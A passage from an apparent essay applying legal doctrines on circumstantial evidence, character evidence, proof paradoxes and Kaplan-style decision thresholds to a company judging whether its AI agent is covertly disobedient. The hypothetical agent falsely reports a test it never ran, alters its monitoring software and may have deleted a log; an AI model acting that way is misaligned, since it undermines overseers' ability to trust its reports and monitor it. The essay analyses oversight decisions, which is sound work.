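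The Supreme Court of Canada restated this warning in modern terms in *R. v. Villaroman* (2016). Oswald Villaroman had left his laptop at a repair shop, where a technician found child pornography on it. The evidence that he had knowingly possessed the files was mainly circumstantial, and the proof of who had controlled the computer had gaps. The Court recommended telling jurors in such cases that guilt must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. It gave the example of someone who sees a wet road through a window and concludes that it has rained. That conclusion is premature if the pavements are dry, or if a distant noise could be coming from a street-cleaning machine.

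The Court distinguished this warning from the standard of proof, which sets how sure jurors must be in the end. The warning concerns the risk that jurors will fill gaps in the evidence without noticing as they reason toward a verdict.

Courts once held that an innocent explanation must itself rest on proven facts. In Villaroman, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected this rule because it would oblige the accused to prove something. A gap in the evidence can support an innocent explanation if that explanation is reasonable in light of logic and experience. The prosecution need not disprove fanciful possibilities, although the Court admitted that the line between a plausible theory and speculation is not always easy to draw. It held that the trial judge could reasonably have found that the evidence excluded every innocent explanation. It therefore set aside the acquittal that an appeal court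 had entered and sent the case back for a decision on whether the police search had been lawful.

An innocent explanation has to account for the evidence as a whole. In *R. v. Youssef* (2018), the same court upheld convictions for an armed bank robbery after an appeal court had found that the evidence, taken together, excluded any reasonable alternative to guilt. A defendant therefore cannot succeed just by offering a separate excuse for each piece of evidence if it would be incredible for all the excuses to be true. But a few ordinary causes might be enough. A storage fault and a badly worded request could together explain all four of the agent's anomalies. Under the Canadian test, the company could not convict the agent of disobedience unless it had ruled this out.

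### Suspicion and the "divide-and-conquer" mistake

A police stop requires far less certainty, so an officer may act while innocent explanations remain open. In January 1998 a border patrol agent, Clinton Stoddard, learned that a vehicle had set off sensors on a remote Arizona road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, around the time patrols left the area to change shifts. Stoddard found a minivan, which slowed sharply as it approached him, and its driver sat rigidly and did not look at him. Two children in the back had their knees unusually high, as if their feet were on cargo, and all three children later waved in an odd, mechanical way for several minutes. The van turned at the last place where it could avoid the checkpoint. Its registered address was four blocks from the Mexican border, in an area notorious for smuggling. Stoddard stopped the van, and the driver, Ralph Arvizu, agreed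 to a search, which uncovered more than 100 pounds of marijuana.

An appeals court decided that the stop was unlawful. It gave no weight to several of the observations because each had a ready innocent explanation. A driver may well slow down on seeing the police, for example. In *U.S. v. Arvizu*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (2002) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the law does not allow this "divide-and-conquer analysis". An officer needs reasonable suspicion based on all the circumstances, a standard well below the balance of probabilities. Rehnquist added that the same behaviour could be unremarkable on a busy San Francisco highway and unusual on a remote road in Arizona.

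The appeals court's method could discard a lot of evidence. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely from a smuggler as from an innocent family, would together multiply the odds of smuggling by 1,024, raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about one half. If a judge dismisses each observation because it is weak, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. Stoddard's observations were surely not all independent, since a nervous driver may both slow down and sit stiffly, but dismissing them all is a much larger mistake than treating them as independent.

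The same issue divided the Supreme Court of the United States in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* in April 2026. At about 2 a.m., a police officer in Washington, D.C., answered a radio call about a suspicious vehicle. Two people ran from a car as he arrived, and the driver began to reverse with a back door still open. The local appeals court disregarded the radio call and the passengers' flight, and found that the late hour and the car's movement did not justify stopping the driver. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the passengers' flight made the driver's behaviour more suspicious, because most drivers whose passengers suddenly ran off would not reverse away without checking the doors.

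Justice Jackson dissented. She agreed that a court must consider the facts together, but pointed out that to write a readable judgment it has to discuss them one at a time, and that it may find some deserve no weight. The radio call, for instance, could have passed on another officer's unsupported hunch. She is right that a court can weigh facts separately, since multiplying likelihood ratios starts the same way. But a court makes a mistake if it drops a fact merely because it has an innocent explanation, or weighs it as if the other facts had never occurred.

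Published cases also make such reasoning look more reliable than it is. Arvizu's case reached the Supreme Court because Stoddard found drugs. A family that an officer stops on similar grounds and releases ten minutes later has no conviction to appeal.

### Character and coincidence

A court may hear about what the accused did on other occasions, but it restricts how the prosecution can use that evidence. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 404 generally bars the argument that someone has a bad character and therefore probably committed the act in question. Such a bar can lead to results like the one in the Vermont case, where the jury acquitted the police officer without hearing four similar accounts.

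The bar on character evidence applies even when character is relevant. A person who has stolen five times is more likely to steal than one who never has. The usual reason for the bar is the fear that jurors will give past thefts too much weight, or will convict somebody who probably did not commit this theft because they think he deserves punishment for the others. The bar also gives police a reason to look for evidence about the crime itself when they have a suspect with a record.

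The doctrine of chances lets some of this evidence in for another purpose. In its classic case, an English court tried George Joseph Smith in 1915 for murdering a woman he had married, who had drowned in her bath. Smith claimed that she had fainted. The court heard that two other women he had married had also drowned in their baths, and he stood to gain financially from all three deaths. Harvard Wiki's *Rex v. Smith*, a teaching page, explains that one such drowning could easily be an accident, but that when the same apparent accident keeps happening, someone is probably causing it. On this view, the jury considers how unlikely it is that an innocent husband would have this happen three times, and need not ask what kind of man Smith was.

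The law professor Edward Imwinkelried regards an American case, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Martha L. Woods, Appellant* (Winter, 1973), as the model of this reasoning. Martha Woods stood trial over the death of Paul, her eight-month-old foster son, whom she was planning to adopt. The pathologist was only 75 per cent certain that somebody had smothered Paul. He thought an unknown disease might have killed the boy, and agreed that this was a reasonable doubt. The prosecution then showed that nine children in Woods's care or within her reach since 1945 had suffered at least twenty episodes of cyanosis, in which the skin turns blue from lack of oxygen, and that seven of them had died. The jury convicted her of first-degree murder and seven other charges.

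A certainty of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. If the other children's history was even ten times as likely on the assumption that Woods smothered Paul as on the assumption that he died naturally, the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97 per cent. The ratio of ten is illustrative, and would be too high if the children shared an innocent cause. The most obvious such cause, an inherited disease, is less plausible here because Paul was a foster child and Judy, another child whom Woods allegedly mistreated, was adopted.

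In an English case, by contrast, prosecutors accused a mother of smothering two of her babies and relied on the death of a third to suggest a pattern. Because the babies were siblings, a hereditary condition could have affected all three. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003.

Judge Widener, one of the three judges who heard the appeal in *United States v. Martha L. Woods*, objected to the use of the other children's histories, especially as proof that a crime had occurred at all. Statisticians later raised a similar objection in the cases against nurses.

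It is also doubtful that the doctrine of chances avoids reasoning from character. The earlier episodes make murder more probable in Paul's case largely because someone who has smothered one child is more likely to smother another. The doctrine adds the requirements that the episodes be closely similar and occur far more often than chance would produce. The company can use both requirements to judge how strongly its anomalies count as evidence. It does not need the doctrine to justify considering them, because it is trying to learn the agent's disposition.

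### Scots law and the second source

Scots law also requires at least two independent sources of evidence for each crucial fact before a court can convict. The crucial facts are that someone committed the crime and that it was the accused. A single witness is not enough, however credible, and even a confession needs support from another source. The second source may be circumstantial evidence.

The Scottish rule requiring two independent sources is a crude measure of the strength of evidence. One source with a likelihood ratio of 100 is stronger than two independent sources with a ratio of 5 each, which together give 25, but only the pair would satisfy a Scottish court. The rule makes more sense if one doubts the estimates. The figure of 100 may rest on the assumption that a witness is honest or a machine works, and if that assumption is wrong, a case with only that source fails. By this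 reasoning, two anomalies that both rest on the company's monitoring software count as one source.

Scottish courts have gradually relaxed the requirement for corroboration in criminal cases. In *Moorov v HM Advocate* (1930), they accepted that a witness to one crime can corroborate a witness to another if the accused is clearly the same person and the crimes are closely linked in time, character and circumstances. Several victims who were each alone with the accused can therefore support one another's accounts, much as under the doctrine of chances. Lord Carloway, a senior judge, proposed abolishing the requirement after a review in 2010 and 2011. Other judges opposed the change, and the Scottish government dropped it in 2015, although by 2022 two thirds of the judges favoured abolition.

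Recent changes concern rape cases, which often have only one direct witness. In 2023 seven judges held that a woman's distress after an alleged rape could corroborate her account that she had not consented. In 2024 nine judges went further and held that what she said shortly afterwards could also corroborate it. A second person may report her distress or her words, but the information still comes from her. Such corroboration protects better against a witness who later changes her story than against one who was mistaken or untruthful from the start.

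### What a clean record does for a defendant

English law lets a defendant's good record count in two ways. Two decisions of the 1990s, *R v Vye* and *R v Aziz*, entitled every accused person of good character to have the judge tell the jury about its relevance, as *Good Character Directions in Criminal Trials* (2015) explains. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 18 selected guidance on approaching questions*, this direction covers both credibility, or how far the jury should believe what the accused says, and propensity, or how likely such a person is to have committed the offence.

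The full direction is for defendants of "absolute" good character, who have no convictions or cautions and face no allegation of other reprehensible conduct. Judges may treat someone with an old and trivial conviction as having "effective" good character. Judges also explain that good character is no defence, because every offender had committed no crimes before their first.

In *Hunter & Ors v R* (2015), the Court of Appeal heard appeals from five convicted men about such directions. An earlier decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court, obliged the judges to keep the direction for people of absolute good character. They did so with evident reluctance, according to the barrister Stanbury (2015) in *Bad News for Good Character (R v Hunter)*. Their scepticism has some merit, since many offenders are never caught.

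The agent's record of 200,000 tasks "without a known violation" has the same weakness, but it can also be compared to an accused person's good character. The company has already allowed for the record's bearing on propensity by starting from 1 per cent instead of 5. The record may also affect credibility, because a manager may be inclined to believe such a reliable program when it describes its change to the monitoring software as a fix. But the agent's report of a test that never ran is a better guide to its credibility than thousands of completed updates, because it shows that the agent's descriptions of its own work can be false, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

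### Rules for courts and rules for reasoning

The arithmetic of ropes and chains applies to any inference, in or out of court. Other courtroom rules depend on what a conviction does to a person. A defendant doesn't have to prove an innocent explanation, because the state is trying to take away his liberty and has the means to investigate. A company deciding whether to block a program's access to a folder can reasonably ask for records showing that the clean-up script ran. Fairness to the accused is also a reason to punish people for what they did rather than what they are like, but it doesn't justify continuing to give an agent access to valuable systems. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that decision-makers outside the criminal courts may add up accusations that a jury would never hear.

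One argument for keeping character evidence from juries is that jurors usually hear only one case, have no experience of how often such evidence misleads, and in many countries give no reasons that anyone could check. The company's reviewers can write down the likelihood ratio they give each anomaly and revise it later. They can still be prejudiced, though, as the medical experts in the de Berk case were. Courts deal with this risk by excluding the evidence, but a company that needs the evidence can use blinding instead.

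The effect on investigators also matters outside court. If staff blame the suspected agent whenever a file disappears, nobody will check the storage system.

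## Is a high probability enough to act on?

Suppose the company calculates an 86 per cent probability that its agent is covertly disobedient. Whether that could ever justify blaming the agent depends on what proof is. Ross defines legal probabilism as the view that proving a claim means justifying a probability for it above some threshold. If the threshold is the balance of probabilities, 86 per cent is enough. Opponents hold that no probability, however high, amounts to proof by itself. Their main argument relies on imaginary cases called the proof paradoxes.

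### The rodeo, the bus and the prison yard

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which the organisers count 1,000 spectators, although only 499 people paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody can show who paid. Each spectator is 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, which satisfies the balance of probabilities. By this reasoning, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

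The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) discusses this case alongside two others. In the Blue Bus case, a bus runs down a colour-blind pedestrian and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town, so the bus was probably one of theirs. In the prison yard case, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and no evidence shows which one took no part, so each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

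Many people would still refuse to hold the spectator, the bus company or the prisoner responsible. Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments, and courts have shown it too. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes how a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car in 1941. She could not identify the bus, but only one company ran a regular line on that street, so she sued it. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but ruled that this was not enough.

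All these cases rest on bare statistical evidence, which makes a claim probable only through the frequency of something in a group. Puzzlingly, courts readily accept other evidence that is no more reliable. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine an eyewitness who says that the bus was blue and who is right about 70 per cent of the buses she identifies as blue. A court may rely on her testimony but would normally reject evidence that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses, even though the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent in both cases.

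The same difference appears outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets does not know that it has lost, even after the draw. They do know once they read the winning numbers in a newspaper and see that their ticket doesn't match, even if the chance of error, allowing for misprints, is also one in a million.

### What the statistics might lack

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference using the idea of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, and the reader would have believed something else. But the odds of the lottery would have been the same, so someone relying on them would still have believed that the ticket lost. If a red bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably not have called it blue, but the Blue Bus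 company would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses.

They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only people it knows to be guilty and another that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism", a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* They distrust bare statistics because of their effect on incentives. If the figures from the rodeo were enough to win a lawsuit, a spectator would face the same evidence whether or not he paid, so the law would give him no reason to pay.

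Smith objects that nobody can check whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding who is guilty. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till records show that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe with one of the televisions. The evidence is sensitive if Joe stole the television on impulse, because otherwise he would have gone home without one, but it is not sensitive if he is the customer who paid, and the court has the same evidence in both cases. Smith also points out that evidence for a false claim is never sensitive to it, yet a court may reasonably rely on a witness who, unknown to the court, is lying.

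Smith proposes normic support instead. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If an eyewitness says the bus was blue but it was red, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or that the red bus carried a blue company's logo. If the only evidence was the market share and the bus was red, no explanation is needed, because some of the town's buses are red and this happened to be one of them. A false verdict can have normic support, so under Smith's theory a court is not at fault merely for believing a convincing liar.

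Whether an error needs a special explanation may depend on who is asking. Ross points out that a psychologist who knows how often eyewitnesses make mistakes might not find another one surprising. A related problem arises when police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. Smith holds that such a match lacks normic support. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if so, virtually no other evidence that courts use has normic support either.

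The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that proof must rule out every relevant possibility of error, and that a possibility can be relevant without being probable. In the prison yard, the obvious possibility is that the accused is the prisoner who took no part, and the 99 per cent figure does not rule it out. This proposal depends on someone deciding which possibilities are relevant, and a suspicious manager and the agent's supplier could easily disagree about that. Sarah Moss proposes that a court must have knowledge, but that this can be knowledge of a probability. A civil court would have to know that the defendant is probably liable, and a criminal court would have to know at least that guilt is extremely likely. If bare statistics cannot provide this kind of knowledge, they do not meet Moss's standard.

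The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think courts compare explanations rather than measure probabilities. Under their relative plausibility theory, a court decides whether one side's explanation is sufficiently more plausible than the other's to meet the standard of proof. It considers, for example, how simple each explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers and how well it fits with background knowledge. Allen and Pardo have also argued that the choice of group in a statistical case is arbitrary. One could treat a rodeo spectator as a member of the crowd, or as one of the many people with no history of trespassing, and reach different probabilities. Critics reply that this problem affects all evidence. An eyewitness, for example, may belong both to the group of witnesses who give detailed descriptions and to the group who are nervous.

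### In defence of a threshold

Probabilists can answer that the reluctance is a mistake. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, so preferring them to equally accurate statistics may be a bias. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan add that people may judge invented cases differently from realistic ones.

Ross gives a realistic case in which refusing to use statistics would have been unjust. Workers who developed fatal diseases from asbestos had often worked for several employers, each of which had negligently exposed them to it. These workers could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. British courts allowed them to rely on statistics about exposure and risk, because otherwise negligent employers would have escaped liability.

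A different reply accepts the reluctance and explains it in terms of probability. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that when a plaintiff offers nothing but a statistic, the court has reason to wonder what evidence is missing and should lower its estimate. This works better for the bus than for the prison yard, where there is no further evidence to find. It applies well to the company, which can usually find more. A manager who wants to blame the agent solely because of statistics about its type should have to explain why nobody examined the agent's own access records.

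In *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, Lazic (2026) argues that explanation and probability are compatible because they describe the same task at different levels. For example, one can say that a program sorts numbers from lowest to highest, or one can specify the steps by which it does so. Similarly, relative plausibility theory describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory provides a method for doing it. Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency requirements must follow the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds.

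Lazic's argument answers the complaint that probability theory cannot take account of how well an explanation fits the evidence as a whole, since no one has to assess each item separately. He also suggests allowing for missing evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The company's four anomalies have a combined ratio of 625, which raises the probability of disobedience from 1 to 86 per cent. A power of one half reduces the ratio to 25 and the probability to 20 per cent. Lazic concedes that choosing the power may be hard, and here the choice determines the result.

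But the argument doesn't resolve the proof paradoxes. The posterior odds that a given prisoner joined the attack are 99 to 1. If relative plausibility is just posterior odds, his guilt is 99 times as plausible as his innocence, and the reason for refusing to convict him must be something other than relative plausibility.

Comparing only two explanations can also mislead, because both may be wrong. Suppose the company gives disobedience a probability of 40 per cent and a storage fault 10 per cent, leaving 50 per cent for causes nobody has mentioned. Disobedience is then four times as likely as a storage fault, but it is still probably false.

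### Adding up claims and adding up statistics

Another objection to probabilism is the conjunction problem. If a plaintiff must prove two independent claims and shows that each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent, just short of the balance of probabilities. A simple probability threshold would therefore reject the case, whereas the common law arguably treats the whole case as proven if each part is.

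Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, suggests comparing the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately. The chance is 21 per cent that only the first claim is true, 21 per cent that only the second is, and 9 per cent that neither is. The plaintiff's account, at 49 per cent, is more likely than any of these. But together the alternatives come to 51 per cent, so the plaintiff's account as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true.

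Lazic multiplies the odds on the two claims, .7/.3 × .7/.3, and gets odds of 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. This is the ratio of the chance that both claims are true to the chance that neither is, .49 to .09, and it leaves out the cases in which only one is true. When those cases are included, the odds that both claims are true are 49 to 51. Lazic makes a stronger point when he observes that the joint probability does not matter if the law requires only that each claim meet the standard.

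Hedden and Colyvan recommend assessing the whole case in light of all the evidence. This helps when the claims support each other. Suppose the company is 70 per cent sure that the agent deliberately deleted the log, and 90 per cent sure that, if it did, it also lied about the test. The chance that it did both is then 63 per cent. That is still lower than the chance that it deliberately deleted the log, so the company should not announce that the agent did both merely because it has proved each claim separately.

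Several pieces of evidence for a single claim have the opposite effect, as they did for the agent's disposition. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, uses this to challenge everyone who rejects bare statistics. In his version of the bus case, Blue runs 75 per cent of the buses on the route and Red runs 25 per cent. The bus left tyre marks that only one brand of tyre could make. That brand is used on 90 per cent of Blue's buses and 5 per cent of Red's. Police also find a hubcap of a type fitted to 96 per cent of Blue's buses and 2 per cent of Red's.

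The market shares give odds of 3 to 1 that the vehicle was Blue's. The tyre marks multiply these odds by 18 and the hubcap by 48, which brings them to 2,592 to 1 if the types of tyre and hubcap are independent within each fleet. Ross thinks it hard to accept that the victim should still lose, even though all the evidence is statistical.

Anyone who rejects the single statistic but accepts the three together has to explain the difference, and Ross argues that the leading theories cannot easily do so. The chance of winning three 100-ticket lotteries in a row is one in a million, the same as the chance of winning a single lottery with a million tickets. If those odds are not enough for a person to know they will lose the single lottery, it is unclear why they would be enough to know they won't win all three.

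Ross suggests a psychological explanation. Jurors tend to organise evidence into a story, and they can easily picture a blue bus skidding and losing a hubcap. To picture a red bus, they must imagine several coincidences. But how easily people can imagine an event is an imperfect guide to whether it happened. Ross adds that the same preference for stories may explain why people trust an eyewitness more than market-share evidence. If it does, the intuitions behind the original paradoxes are doubtful too.

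Unlike the market share, the tyre marks and the hubcap would also almost certainly have been different if a red bus had caused the accident, because only about one red bus in 1,000 has both the tyres and the hubcaps in question. Ross underrates this difference when he claims that the evidence would have been the same. Someone who thinks proof requires sensitivity can therefore reject the market share alone and still, arguably, accept the three pieces of evidence together.

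### A figure about the type and traces of the agent

The company might have both kinds of evidence. Suppose an audit finds that 3 per cent of agents of this type, with records as clean as this agent's, are covertly disobedient. None of these theories would allow the company to blame the agent on that basis, because it is 97 per cent likely to be sound. But the company can use that 3 per cent as its prior. If each of the four anomalies has a likelihood ratio of 5, together they raise the probability that the agent is covertly disobedient from 3 per cent to about 95 per cent.

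The theories would lead to different conclusions if the audit figure were higher, say 86 per cent, and this agent had shown no anomalies. A probabilist could treat that figure like the 86 per cent that comes from the four anomalies, provided that the evidence is equally complete. Supporters of the other theories would see a version of the prison yard case, because the audit would have produced the same figure even if this agent were one of the sound 14 per cent.

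The anomalies are more like the tyre marks. Staff can trace all of them to the agent itself except the missing log, which is therefore weaker evidence about anything this agent did. The theories ask different things of this evidence:

| Theory | What the company needs before it blames the agent |
|---|---|
| Probability threshold | A probability of disobedience above the chosen standard, given all the evidence |
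| Sensitivity | Good reason to think that staff would not have reached the same conclusion about a sound agent |
| Normic support | Evidence that would need a special explanation if the agent were sound |
| Relevant alternatives | Records that rule out the clean-up script, a storage fault, a badly worded request and forgetting |
| Relative plausibility | An account of disobedience that explains the events sufficiently better than the best innocent account |

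The anomalies satisfy sensitivity if sound agents rarely produce four such events in six weeks, but not if staff classify whatever the suspected agent does as an anomaly, because they would then have found anomalies in a sound agent too. The medical experts treated deaths on Lucia de Berk's shifts this way.

Adding up weak signs can produce a high probability more easily than it can produce normic support. It would be improbable for all four anomalies to have innocent causes, but in Smith's theory an improbable event, such as somebody winning a lottery, need not be abnormal. More anomalies of the same kind might therefore never provide normic support, even if they raised the probability of disobedience to 99 per cent. A command history showing that the agent opened the folder, searched for the log and deleted it would provide more support, because it would call for a special explanation if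 the agent were innocent. The result about anomalies is uncomfortable for Smith's theory, because a long series of unlikely coincidences does seem to be a reason to reject the innocent account.

Under Gardiner's theory, the company cannot yet blame the agent, however high the probability, because nobody has ruled out the ordinary causes. A probabilist would also want the company to check those causes, since excluding each one would change the likelihood ratios, so in practice the theories recommend much the same investigation. Their advice differs mainly when the investigation is over and the company still has only a high probability.

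### Precautions that assign no blame

Before that point the company may want to restrict the agent without accusing it of anything. Arguably, the objections to bare statistics do not apply to such a restriction. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can make an action rational even if they cannot justify a belief. If a deli has often sold bad sandwiches, a customer can reasonably avoid today's without establishing that they are bad. Similarly, because 3 per cent of such agents are disobedient, the company can require this one to get approval before deleting a backup, without concluding that it is disobedient. Whether 3 per cent is high enough depends on how much harm would come from restricting an obedient agent and how much from leaving a disobedient one unrestricted.

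The other answer is that suspicion can wrong someone even before a verdict. Smith argues that merely prosecuting Joe because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen would seriously wrong him, and that even privately believing he is a thief would be unjust to him. The legal scholar David Wasserman similarly argued that judging a person as a member of a group ignores his capacity to act differently from the others. Whether an AI agent can be wronged in this way is a separate question.

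The argument about incentives applies to precautions even if an agent cannot be wronged. If the company restricts every agent of this type regardless of how it behaves, an agent that behaves well for strategic reasons gains nothing by continuing. Ross doubts that rare cases like the Blue Bus influence how real bus companies behave, and it is equally uncertain whether real agents would respond to such a policy. The company can reduce the problem by making the restriction temporary and lifting it from agents that pass further checks.

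The first answer is more convincing for reversible restrictions, because their justification depends only on the risk. Smith himself allows that one might justifiably believe that Joe is very likely a thief, and a precaution requires only that kind of belief. But if the company suspended the agent because of the 3 per cent figure and, without ever investigating, told the supplier that the agent is disobedient, its accusation would be 97 per cent likely to be false.

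## How sure must one be before each kind of measure?

A 20 per cent suspicion may be enough to suspend the agent, while an 86 per cent suspicion may not be enough to delete it, because only suspension is reversible. The law professor John Kaplan gave a formula for setting such thresholds for juries in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). As Koppl (2018) restates it, a jury should convict only if the expected loss from acquittal exceeds the expected benefit. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

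### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the agent is disobedient, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the company suspends the agent, it makes a mistake only if the agent is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the agent carry on, its expected cost is p × M. Suspension is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the threshold:

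p > F ÷ (F + M)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives Kaplan's version, which in these symbols is p > 1 ÷ (1 + M/F). The two versions are equivalent and depend only on the ratio M/F.

Suppose that suspending an obedient agent for three months would cost the company 10,000 dollars in lost work, and that leaving a disobedient one in place for that time would cost 90,000. Suspension then has the lower expected cost when the probability of disobedience is above a threshold of 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. After the first anomaly, the probability is about 5 per cent. Suspension has an expected cost of 9,500 dollars and inaction 4,500, so the agent should keep working. After the second, the probability is 20 per cent. Suspension now has an expected cost of 8,000 dollars and inaction 18,000, so the company should suspend the agent.

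The loss from a miss includes only what the measure would have prevented. A disobedient agent also does useful work, and Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, subtracts such benefits from the harm when he calculates what a prohibition gains. The comparison also depends on what else the company has done. Once it has suspended the agent, deleting the model prevents little further harm, perhaps only the risk that somebody switches it back on. If permanently losing a sound model would be nine times as bad as that harm, the threshold for deletion is .90.

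The company has three estimates to compare with these thresholds. The probability of disobedience is 86 per cent if the four anomalies are independent, 56 per cent if one pair shares an innocent cause, and 20 per cent if both pairs do.

| Which mistake costs more | Threshold | Estimates that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| A miss, 19 times as much | .05 | 20%, 56% and 86% |
| A miss, 9 times as much | .10 | 20%, 56% and 86% |
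| Neither | .50 | 56% and 86% |
| A false alarm, 3 times as much | .75 | 86% |
| A false alarm, 9 times as much | .90 | None |
| A false alarm, 19 times as much | .95 | None |

Staff who disagree about whether the anomalies share a cause can therefore still agree to suspend the agent. Even if each anomaly were only twice as likely with a disobedient agent as with an obedient one, the probability of disobedience would be 14 per cent, above the .10 threshold for suspension. The case for deletion depends much more on the assumptions. If the initial suspicion were 4 per cent instead of 1, four independent anomalies would raise the probability to 96 per cent, above the .90 threshold for deletion. Whether to delete the model would then depend on a guess about how good the company's checks had been over the previous 18 months.

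A threshold of .10 permits many false alarms. If the company suspended 100 agents that were each 10 per cent likely to be disobedient, it would expect 90 of them to be sound. Suspending them all would cost 900,000 dollars, the same as the damage expected from leaving the 10 disobedient ones in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a threshold does not fix the ratio of false alarms to misses, because that also depends on how many cases fall at each level of probability. A company that wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, whatever their cost, would use a threshold of .50.

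The formula can also set the threshold too low. If a miss were more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would fall below 1 per cent, and by that standard the company should have suspended the agent before it saw any anomaly. The company would usually do better to reduce the harm a miss could do, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach.

A more general objection to Kaplan's approach is that it assumes people can put numbers on harms and compare one person's losses with another's. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the approach might even recommend convicting someone known to be innocent if it were applied case by case. The best solution in theory is also often unavailable, according to the notes, since a court cannot hold someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt. This is less of a problem for the company, which can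 remove one permission at a time.

### Acting on a 6 per cent chance

Schauer and Zeckhauser use the same reasoning to defend acting on very little evidence. If a criminal conviction requires a .95 probability of guilt, a .06 chance of innocence is enough to acquit. They argue that when the harms of wrongly acting against someone and wrongly clearing them are reversed, a .06 chance of guilt should be enough for an adverse decision.

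Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of a school with several applicants for a teaching job, one of whom has a 6 per cent chance of being a sexual harasser of students. The school can reject him privately and without giving reasons. It should choose somebody else, because hiring a harasser would be far worse than losing one good candidate among several. A threshold of .95 is right when wrongly rejecting an applicant is 19 times as bad as hiring a harasser, and reversing that ratio gives a threshold of .05. Schauer and Zeckhauser compare the rejection with delaying a flight because of a small chance that there is a bomb on board.

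Schauer and Zeckhauser qualify the argument in two ways. A school willing to act on so low a probability plausibly has a greater duty to investigate first, although investigation costs money and may leave the probability just as low. It also matters what explains the suspicion in the 94 per cent of cases where the applicant is not a harasser. If the school suspects him because he touched students unusually often in his last job, he has probably done something wrong even if he is not a harasser. Suppose instead that the school knows only that he is called Ralph Bizzle, that a teacher of that name was once convicted of child molestation, and that 17 teachers in the country share the name. The probability is again about 6 per cent, but the other 16 have done nothing suspicious, and Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that people might hesitate to act.

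The company's evidence is more like the touching than the shared name. The agent did report a test it never ran, so even if it is not disobedient, it is unreliable in a way that may justify closer supervision. Reports about a different agent from the same supplier would be more like the case of Ralph Bizzle.

The .06 argument is weakest when many people act on the same information. A teacher rejected by one school may lose little, since he can apply elsewhere. But if every school hears the same rumour and applies the same threshold, an innocent man loses his profession, although each school counted only the loss of one job. Similarly, one company can restrict an agent with little loss, but if every customer restricts the same model because of one shared report, the total loss from a false alarm is much larger than any of them has allowed for.

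### Removing someone already in post

Schauer and Zeckhauser think an employer needs more confidence to dismiss someone than to refuse to hire them, partly because a dismissal is usually more public and so carries more stigma. Stigma raises F but leaves M unchanged, so the threshold rises. If publicly suspending a sound agent would cost 30,000 dollars instead of 10,000, the threshold rises from .10 to .25. On the 20 per cent estimate, the company could then justify a quiet suspension but not a public one.

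Reliance is another reason. People arrange their lives around a job they already have, so losing it disrupts them more than never getting it. A company also comes to rely on an agent. If its staff no longer know how to install updates themselves, suspending a sound agent does more harm than it would have in the first month, and F should include that extra harm.

A clean record also favours the person in post, because it is some evidence of good character. The company already counted that evidence when it lowered its suspicion from 5 per cent to 1, so it should not raise the threshold as well. Separately, the record shows that the agent can do the job, and the company would lose that proven ability by replacing it. A replacement might also be no safer. After one anomaly, the agent is about 5 per cent likely to be disobedient, the same probability the company gave it on its first day and might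 give any untried successor.

Other considerations favour removal. An institution that keeps a known wrongdoer in a public position can seem to approve of what he did. Schauer and Zeckhauser also suspect that people underrate risks spread across many individuals. For example, people might prefer to release 100 individuals who each have a 1 per cent chance of committing a murder within a year, rather than one who has a 50 per cent chance, although the 100 would be expected to commit twice as many murders. Someone who manages 100 slightly suspect AI agents could make the same mistake.

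### A recorder for unproven complaints

An organisation can keep a complaint on record without dismissing it or acting on it. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe how the organisers of American bridge championships did this. Players suspected of secretly signalling to their partners were often innocent, and a single complaint seldom proved much. An official called the recorder could encourage the complainant to go to a disciplinary committee or just note the complaint. If someone later complained about the same player, the recorder considered the earlier complaint when deciding what to advise.

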